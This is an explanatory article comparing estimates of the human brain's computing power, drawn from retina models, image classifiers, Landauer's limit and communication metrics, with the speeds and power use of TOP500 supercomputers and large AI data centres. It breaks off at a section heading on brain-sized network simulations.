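The functional method works out what a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up. The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is a natural place to try this because neuroscientists understand it better than most neural circuits. It processes an image, and about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, send the results to the brain.

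The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988. He treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and movement. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took a computer about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second for each ganglion cell, because people cannot tell separate images apart when they arrive faster than that, and multiplied:

10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 detections a second = 10^9 calculations a second

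He then scaled up by size. In a 2008 version, he gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, took the brain to be about 75,000 times heavier, and rounded the factor to 100,000. That gives 10^14 calculations a second for the brain. If one calculation is about one FLOP, as Carlsmith assumes, this is a ten-thousandth of an exaflop/s, within the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17.

The scaling factor is uncertain. Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure, which cuts the factor to about 4,000 and the result to 4 × 10^12. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by size because retinal tissue is structured differently from the rest of the brain. He preferred to count neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons would overstate the retina's share of the brain.

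Moravec also left out much of what the retina does. The retina anticipates the path of a moving object, adjusts to very different light levels, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot-vision figures to be accurate, so the main doubt is how much computation the missing functions would add. Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina, based on one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second, is at least 10^10 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's.

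### Retina models that need far more computing

Newer models of the retina predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce, and need much more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer neural network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the maximum of 0.8 set by how consistently the cells respond. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a network that carries information forward from one moment to the next, and captured about 80% of the predictable variation in the responses of primate ganglion cells.

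Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each ganglion cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. For a million cells, that is 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. He then scaled all three retina estimates up to the brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Factor | From Moravec | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues | From Batty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
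| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The exaflop/s figure falls well within the range of the newer results. But the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second, and adding more cells enlarges only its last layer. Dividing this computation among ten cells, about the number in a typical experiment, gives 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith divided it among 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel, but says he has no clear way to choose the number. With ten cells per network, the estimate for the whole retina would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^13.

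The networks also seem to do more arithmetic than the task requires. The salamander network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier can take in 60 times as many input values, ten times a second, and name the object in each image with half as much computation. It presumably finds edges as part of that process. Nobody has shown how small a network could be and still predict the retina's spikes, or how accurate the predictions need to be for a person to see normally. Carlsmith therefore counts these models as only weak evidence for a figure above 10^17.

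Scaling up from any of these models assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, it has fewer connections, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction. These differences might mean that the rest of the brain needs more computation per gram. Moravec argued the opposite, that evolution may have packed computation more densely into the retina than elsewhere because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina.

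### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is less well understood than the retina but more like the rest of the cortex. It also has an obvious artificial counterpart in neural networks that classify images. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used the internal features of one such network to predict the spikes of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, where visual processing in the cortex begins. The features accounted for about half of the variation in spiking that the images could explain, slightly more than a network trained directly on the neurons' activity did.

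Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. Given five guesses, it includes the right label 95% of the time, which is roughly human-level on that test. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To turn this into an estimate for the brain, he has to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into the same task, and how much larger the network would have to be to classify images as well as a person can:

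| Share of capacity used for classifying images | Increase needed to reach human level | Estimate for the brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of the primary visual cortex | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, the scaled-up network uses 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of the visual cortex contains between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of them. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

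The allowance for human-level performance is very rough. Classifiers that did well on the usual test lost 40% to 45% of their performance on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to avoid the biases of earlier collections. The middle row's increase comes from a classifier that did better on ObjectNet but needed about 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith says he pulled the 1,000 "out of thin air". Locating several objects in an image also takes more computation than giving the image one label, and an efficient network for locating objects used 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

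The share of the cortex is even harder to estimate, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. A mouse's movements affect the same neurons in its primary visual cortex that respond to what it sees. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkeys and set aside nearly half, because the image explained less than 15% of the variation in those neurons' spikes. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a cautious answer, such as "at least a millionth", may not mean anything.

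Still, he thinks the exercise is weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low. To reach an estimate well above 10^17, someone would have to believe that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the computing needed to replace 1% of the primary visual cortex.

### Drexler's comparison

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with other tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that could match or beat people at transcribing English and Mandarin, needed about 10^9 FLOP/s per stream of speech, so a petaflop/s machine could transcribe a million streams at once. Drexler assumed that following one stream takes more than 0.1% of the brain's activity, so a brain devoted entirely to the task could follow fewer than 1,000. By this measure, the petaflop/s machine has at least 1,000 times the brain's capacity, and the brain's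 capacity is equivalent to no more than 10^12 FLOP/s.

Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If the same work takes 1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that a petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s) exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". His figure is 100 to 1,000 times these two results.

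That margin has to cover whatever the machines leave out. A person listening to speech also follows its meaning and connects it with what they already know, while Deep Speech 2 only transcribed the words. If much of the brain activity that Drexler counted goes into understanding, the machine did a smaller share of the work than he assumed, and the estimate is too low. An inefficient network can also make the estimate too high. Carlsmith did not check Drexler's figures and expects such comparisons to have the same problems as those with the visual cortex.

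Functional estimates have one advantage over spike counts, which is that they are based on software that exists. A mechanistic estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s assumes that someone could write a program that works as well as a brain, whereas Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech using 10^9 FLOP/s. Functional estimates are therefore more relevant for forecasting what human-built systems will need, provided the task matters.

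### Landauer's principle and the energy limit

The limit method starts from the physics of erasing information. A stored bit is either 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it at 0 whichever it was before. Two possible states have become one, so the device's entropy, which measures how many arrangements it could be in, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and the device has to release heat into them. Landauer's principle, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the minimum energy released for each erased bit:

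E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At the brain's temperature of 310 K, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second. Perhaps 40% of the energy goes on upkeep, but Carlsmith ignores this because it changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

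In 2016 Sandberg published a higher limit, 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. He also divided 20 watts by the Landauer energy at body temperature, but used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, a value the formula gives only at about -137 °C. He may have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of ln 2, which would give 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at 310 K. The lower limit is correct, though a factor of 2.3 hardly matters here.

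This limit can rule out some claims about the brain's own operations. The count of membrane molecules described earlier gave nearly 10^25 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would need about 26 kilowatts, over a thousand times what it uses. The limit doesn't rule out the 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for emulating the brain's electrical behaviour and chemistry in detail, because those figures describe the work of a computer running the simulation. A computer may need many FLOP to simulate an event that erases no bits in the brain.

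### From erased bits to FLOP

If the brain worked like an ordinary computer, the conversion to FLOP/s would be simple. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the machine saves an input. This lowers the limit to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Efficient digital designs make about 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

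But nobody knows that the brain works this way, and computing doesn't always require erasing information. In a reversible computation, the inputs can be recovered from the outputs, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. In theory, any program can run reversibly with a modest amount of extra time and memory. Finding the two prime factors of a large number could take an enormous number of FLOP, but the factors contain the same information as the original number, so in principle nothing has to be erased. A brain that used such methods could stay within its energy limit and still do work that a digital computer would need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match.

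To turn the energy limit into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith therefore also has to claim that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception discards huge amounts of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but a person may only need to learn from them whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or right.

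The brain's use of energy gives a more direct argument. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, over ten billion times Landauer's minimum. Even one molecule of ATP, which carries energy around cells, releases about 25 kT. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as a FLOP, which would keep it below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The brain is also warm and noisy, and relies on the diffusion of chemicals, which is irreversible, whereas engineers trying to build reversible computers need extremely precise devices.

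Biology can come close to the physical minimum, though. Kempes and colleagues (2017) calculated that when cells assemble proteins, they use only about ten times the Landauer energy for each amino acid they add. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that the brain may also compute with nearly reversible processes.

Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he doesn't consider the method airtight. The best arguments for the limit come from the amount of energy that spikes and ATP use. These arguments would work just as well without Landauer's principle, so they give no special reason to allow one FLOP for every kT ln 2 of energy. The limit is also too high to settle the exaflop question, since it is 7,000 times one exaflop.

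### Counting messages instead of operations

One can also compare brains and computers by how fast they move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that communication is easier to measure in a brain than computation, because spikes carry most of the long-distance messages. Communication also uses a large share of the brain's energy, at least 10% by the page's estimate.

TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It comes from Graph 500, a benchmark that ranks supercomputers by how quickly they search a large random network of points joined by links, called edges. The machine starts at one point, follows its edges to every neighbour, then follows the neighbours' edges, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors.

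AI Impacts estimates the brain's score on this test by treating neurons as the nodes of a network and synapses as its edges, and counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the result is 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The highest score in the November 2014 rankings was about 0.23 × 10^14, from the American supercomputer Sequoia, which had therefore already reached the low end of the brain's estimated range.

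To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers with known scores for both arithmetic and communication. They managed about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or one traversal for roughly every 530 FLOP. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by 530 gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. (The page also quotes an average of 1.7 billion, which would raise the result by about 12%.)

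The communication estimate starts from the same count of spikes through synapses as the mechanistic method, although AI Impacts presents it as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these spikes, while the conversion from communication to computation allows 530. The only new information is the figure of 530, which comes entirely from supercomputers.

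There is little reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. Engineers decide how to divide a machine's cost and power between arithmetic and communication, and their decisions have changed over time. Older processors did less arithmetic per byte moved than current AI chips do. Brains evolved with different materials and for different tasks. Nodes in the benchmark have 32 links on average, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron by AI Impacts' count. A supercomputer can also search any network loaded into its memory, while a spike can only follow its neuron's existing connections. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the ratio is likely to be.

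Christiano suggested comparing the brain instead with a single Nvidia V100 chip. By his rough estimate, neurons exchange about 10^11 bytes a second with their neighbours and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. The V100 can move 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 bytes a second to other chips. Since the chip communicates faster than the brain, one might guess that it also does arithmetic at least as fast, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

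But the same reasoning gives a much higher estimate when applied to memory. Carlsmith points out that if each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's storage would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together those chips perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the estimate rises from a ten-thousandth of an exaflop/s to between 0.3 and 3 exaflop/s. Carlsmith has not checked the communication estimates in detail and gives them little weight.

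### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method. The other methods affect his confidence in it more than they change his range of estimates. Taking all the methods together, he concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

He gives more detailed probabilities for the narrower question of the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a working model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

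| FLOP/s required | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | About 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | About 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | About 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | About 20% |
| More than 10^21 | About 5% |

On these figures, there is about a 75% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough, so an exaflop/s is probably at least ten times what such a model needs. Carlsmith also thinks modelling every neuron and synapse may be unnecessary. Neurons often work in large groups that carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a program might replace a whole group with a few numbers.

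These are the judgements of one person, trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, on a question where neuroscientists have no consensus. He interviewed people who were willing to discuss it, some of them recommended by other interviewees, and did not try to find a representative sample of experts. He thinks this probably favoured those who expect lower figures. Many interviewees told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, from the tradition a scientist trained in, or from wanting one's own research to be important.

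## How much computing power do the largest machines have?

A computer's speed is much easier to establish than a brain's, because its operators can time it on a problem that takes a known number of operations. The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers this way twice a year since 1993. Its latest list, announced on 16 November (TOP500, 2026), has the same ten fastest machines as the June list, and five of them reach an exaflop/s. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists their speeds and power consumption, and *Highlights* (TOP500, 2026) gives their theoretical peak speeds.

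| Machine | Location | Measured speed, exaflop/s | Theoretical peak, exaflop/s | Share of peak | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | California, US | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Tennessee, US | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Illinois, US | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | 15.8 |

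If the brain's equivalent is one exaflop/s, each of these machines matches it in arithmetic speed. They use far more electricity, though. LineShine draws as much power as two million 20-watt brains. All 500 machines on the list have a combined speed of 19.57 exaflop/s.

### What the Linpack test measures

The measured speeds come from a program called High-Performance Linpack, which solves a large set of simultaneous equations. With just two equations, 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10, doubling the second and subtracting the first removes x and leaves 5y = 15, so y is 3 and x is 1. Linpack eliminates unknowns in much the same way, but from millions of equations, each containing all the unknowns.

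Solving a system of n linear equations takes about ⅔n³ FLOP. Ten million equations need about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a machine that solves them in five minutes runs at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly LineShine's speed.

Engineers calculate the theoretical peak without running a test. They multiply the number of cores (the parts of a processor that each carry out their own instructions) by the clock rate and by the number of FLOP a core can do in one tick of the clock. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second and a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, which is 128 FLOP per core per tick. Real programs fall short of the peak because cores have to wait for data and for one another. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine but is second on the list because it reaches a smaller share of its peak.

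That share depends on software as well as hardware. Shortly before the June 2022 list, Frontier was running at only about half an exaflop/s. Scott Atchley, chief technology officer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalls in ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?* that changing one line of software raised its speed to just under an exaflop/s.

### Why LineShine's speed can fall to 22 petaflop/s

Linpack suits computers unusually well. A set of n equations has n² coefficients, but solving it takes ⅔n³ FLOP. With ten million equations, that is several million operations for every coefficient. The machine can therefore fetch a block of numbers from memory once and do a lot of arithmetic with it.

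Many scientific problems don't allow this. In a model of heat spreading through a block of metal, the temperature at each point depends directly on only the points around it, so each equation contains just a few of the unknowns. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) test uses equations of this kind. The program starts with a guess at the answer and improves it in repeated rounds. In a typical step it reads a coefficient from memory and does just one multiplication and one addition with it, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

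On HPCG, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, which is 1% of its Linpack speed and 0.8% of its theoretical peak. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), this is still the best HPCG result in the world. The other machines rank differently on HPCG than on the main list, which uses Linpack. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer in ninth place on the main list, reaches 16 petaflop/s on HPCG and is faster than Frontier, which is three times as fast on Linpack.

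Simulating spikes at synapses probably resembles HPCG more than Linpack. For each spike, the program has to fetch a synaptic weight from memory and may do only one addition with it. A machine that runs Linpack at an exaflop/s might therefore run a model of the brain at only a small fraction of that speed.

Neither HPCG nor Linpack represents every kind of scientific job. Atchley told ITPro that some scientific jobs on Frontier have exceeded an exaflop/s, though he did not give their precision. In 2002, Jack Dongarra, one of Linpack's creators, described the test's weakness as "just one application and one number".

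### The same chips at lower precision

Linpack uses 64-bit numbers throughout. A variant called HPL-MxP does most of its arithmetic with shorter numbers to get an approximate answer, then corrects that answer until it is as accurate as the 64-bit version. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on this test, 9.2 times its ordinary Linpack speed. LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, only 3.6 times its Linpack speed, and drops to fourth place. TOP500 attributes this to its lack of special circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

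CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, gains the most from mixed precision. TOP500 lists it at 135 petaflop/s on Linpack, 3.3 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test and 3.76 petaflop/s on HPCG. Its mixed-precision result is almost 900 times its HPCG result.

Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, shows the effect of precision on its own. It has more than 4,000 AMD chips and entered the November list in 14th place, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility that runs Lux, gives these figures in its specifications:

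| Precision | Lux's speed | Compared with FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 317 petaflop/s | 1 |
| FP8 | 20 exaflop/s | 63 times |
| FP4 | 40 exaflop/s | 126 times |

Going from 64 bits to 8 means halving the precision three times, and a fourfold gain each time would make the machine 64 times as fast. Lux is therefore close to the top of Sharma's range of two to four times per halving, although going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles its speed.

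If the brain's computing power is one exaflop, Lux has a third as much at FP64 and 20 times as much at FP8. Which comparison is more appropriate depends on how precise the brain's operations are. If a synapse stores about five bits, which is within the range Carlsmith collected, it has 32 distinguishable strengths. An 8-bit number can represent all of them because it can take up to 256 values, but a 4-bit number can take at most 16, which is slightly too few.

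A program might need more than five bits in some places, even if the synapses don't. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and 10,000 numbers between 0 and 31 can add up to as much as 310,000, which takes 19 bits to store. AI chips commonly handle this by multiplying short numbers and keeping the running total in a longer format. Five bits could also be too coarse for learning. They give 32 levels, and one step is about 3% of the full range, so a program that always rounded to the nearest level would lose every change of 1%. It could avoid this by rounding at random, so that a 1% increase moved the value up a whole level about a third of the time.

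Of the common formats, 8-bit arithmetic therefore seems the closest match, which agrees with Carlsmith's guess. Using 16-bit speeds is more cautious and usually halves a machine's figure. For a comparison with synapses, the 64-bit speeds on the main TOP500 list understate what these machines could do, at least where arithmetic limits their speed.

### AI data centres

The TOP500 ranks only machines whose operators run Linpack and submit the result, and most of the largest AI data centres are missing. Some owners of conventional supercomputers don't submit results either. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) gives China's national laboratories and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois as examples. Microsoft's Eagle, built with Nvidia H100 chips, is one of the AI machines that do appear, in seventh place with 561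 petaflop/s.

AI companies rarely publish full details of their sites, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates their size. Its analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images, because computers that use more electricity give off more heat. They use the cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers can draw, then estimate the computing capacity from that power and the types of chip the owner is likely to have installed. At a Google building in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

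Epoch expresses capacity in H100-equivalents. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gave Epoch's November total as 15.8 million across 96 sites. That included 2,120,369 at the two largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis and Stargate Abilene in Texas. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, and Oracle owns Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses.

Epoch AI's newer count of 99 sites puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene at 1,019,000, or nearly 2.5 million together. The change is at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed at 946 megawatts on 6 November, compared with 1,246 in the newer count. Epoch AI had earlier projected about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 from July, and adding Abilene's million gives ITPro's figure.

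The planned number of chips provides another check on Abilene's total. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Eight buildings would hold 400,000, so the site's total works out to about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. This matches the rated 8-bit speed, relative to an H100, of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's large server racks.

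The total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents also looks reasonable. Epoch's 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing, which would mean about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the five largest sites range from about 790 to 1,240. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so the world total would be about 34 million H100-equivalents, and perhaps anywhere from 20 to 53 million. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 15 million are installed worldwide, but this lower bound is very low, since Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025.

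### From H100-equivalents to zettaflop/s

Epoch defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for the chip, but only for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and most other AI chips slow down by a similar factor. For Colossus 2, the conversion is:

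1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits

or about 1.5 × 10^21 at 16 bits. The other large sites work out as follows:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Zettaflop/s at 16 bits | Zettaflop/s at 8 bits | Power for computing, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1,037 |
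| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 636 |

Calling these sites "exaflop-scale" therefore understates them by a factor of about a thousand.

AI data centres would score much lower on a 64-bit test. If Colossus 2's chips slowed down as much as Lux's do between 8-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, its peak would fall from 2,920 exaflop/s to about 46. That would still be 17 times LineShine's peak, but Colossus 2's real 64-bit peak could be far lower, because Nvidia has cut back 64-bit arithmetic in some of its recent AI chips.

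The figures for AI sites are also theoretical peaks, whereas LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s is a measurement. Large training runs typically sustain about 30% to 50% of their chips' peak. A site is also not necessarily one computer, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Several companies may share the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding-software company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2.

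These numbers will soon be out of date. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site would be ten times as powerful in about two years. The combined speed of the TOP500 machines has grown more slowly, by only 4.4% in the six months to November.

### How many brains is that?

Dividing a machine's speed by an estimate of the brain's speed gives a number of "brains". The table does this for LineShine's speeds on Linpack and HPCG, and for Colossus 2's peak speed at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the numbers for Colossus 2 would double.

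| Estimate for one brain, FLOP/s | LineShine, Linpack | LineShine, HPCG | Colossus 2, 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 2,200 | 22 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 22 | 0.22 | 15,000 |
| 10^18 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 1,500 |
| 10^21 | 0.0022 | 0.000022 | 1.5 |

The number of brains a machine equals varies by a factor of 100 million depending on the brain estimate used. LineShine's scores on its two tests differ by only a factor of 100, but the choice of test can still determine whether the machine exceeds a brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, LineShine equals 22 brains on Linpack and less than a quarter of one on HPCG.

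Colossus 2 exceeds the highest estimate in the table, and Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is very unlikely to take more than that. If he is right about the brain and Epoch is right about the site, the largest AI data centre very probably has enough arithmetic speed to match a brain, though it may lack the software, memory or communication to do so.

The communication problem could be severe. CHIE-4, which also uses Nvidia's AI chips, runs HPCG almost 900 times more slowly than the mixed-precision test. If Colossus 2 slowed down by that factor from its 16-bit peak, it would manage about 1.7 exaflop/s, less than the computing power of two brains at 10^18 flop/s each. But nobody has shown that reproducing the brain's abilities requires software like HPCG. The large AI models that these sites run consist mostly of dense arithmetic, which the chips are designed to do.

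### Work per watt

LineShine performs 52 billion 64-bit FLOP/s (52 gigaflop/s) per watt. KAIROS, a small French machine, is the most efficient on the TOP500, at 73 gigaflop/s per watt. For AI hardware, dividing Colossus 2's peak by the electrical power it uses for computing gives about 2,300 gigaflop/s per watt at 8 bits and 1,200 at 16 bits. That power also supplies the other parts of the servers and the network between them, for which Epoch AI often allows a factor of 1.74. This implies about 4,000 gigaflop/s per watt at 8 bits for the AI chips alone.

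The brain's 20 watts would therefore support about 10^12 FLOP/s on LineShine at 64 bits and 5 × 10^13 on Colossus 2 at 8 bits. The AI chips alone would reach 8 × 10^13. The Colossus 2 figure is near the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17.

The next table shows how many times more FLOP/s per watt the brain would deliver than each machine. A number below one means the machine is more efficient.

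| Estimate for one brain, FLOP/s | Brain, gigaflop/s per watt | Compared with LineShine, 64-bit | Compared with Colossus 2, 16-bit | Compared with Colossus 2, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 500 | 9.6 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 10^15 | 50,000 | 960 | 43 | 21 |
| 10^17 | 5 million | 96,000 | 4,300 | 2,100 |
| 10^18 | 50 million | 960,000 | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| 10^21 | 50 billion | 960 million | 43 million | 21 million |

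The popular comparison of a 20-watt brain with a 20-megawatt supercomputer doing the same work matches the 10^18 row, which assumes that the brain performs 10^18 FLOP/s. LineShine uses about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s, so the brain seems about a million times as efficient. But this result depends on both the 10^18 estimate and the use of 64-bit arithmetic. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and AI hardware uses 8-bit arithmetic, the brain's advantage shrinks to a factor of 21. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 does nearly five times as much computation per watt as the brain.

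The power figures leave out some factors on both sides. Colossus 2's efficiency is calculated at peak speed, and if a program reached only 40% of that speed, the brain's relative efficiency would be 2.5 times as high. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to a data centre's power. The brain also needs a heart and lungs to support it, and the whole human body uses roughly 100 watts at rest. Each of these corrections is at most a factor of five, but memory access can matter much more. On the memory-bound HPCG benchmark, LineShine delivers only about half a gigaflop/s per watt, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would be 96,000 times as efficient.

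## Can an exaflop machine simulate a human brain?

Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10^14) synapses that ran on most of the LineShine supercomputer. But nobody has yet reproduced what a human brain does by copying its structure in a computer. CerebroSim's neurons are heavily simplified, its wiring is largely random, and its synapses cannot learn.

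Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it wasn't there.

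Most researchers use "simulation" more loosely, to mean any run of a brain model. The brain-sized networks are simulations only in this sense, because their activity resembles a real brain's in broad outline at best.

### The largest networks so far

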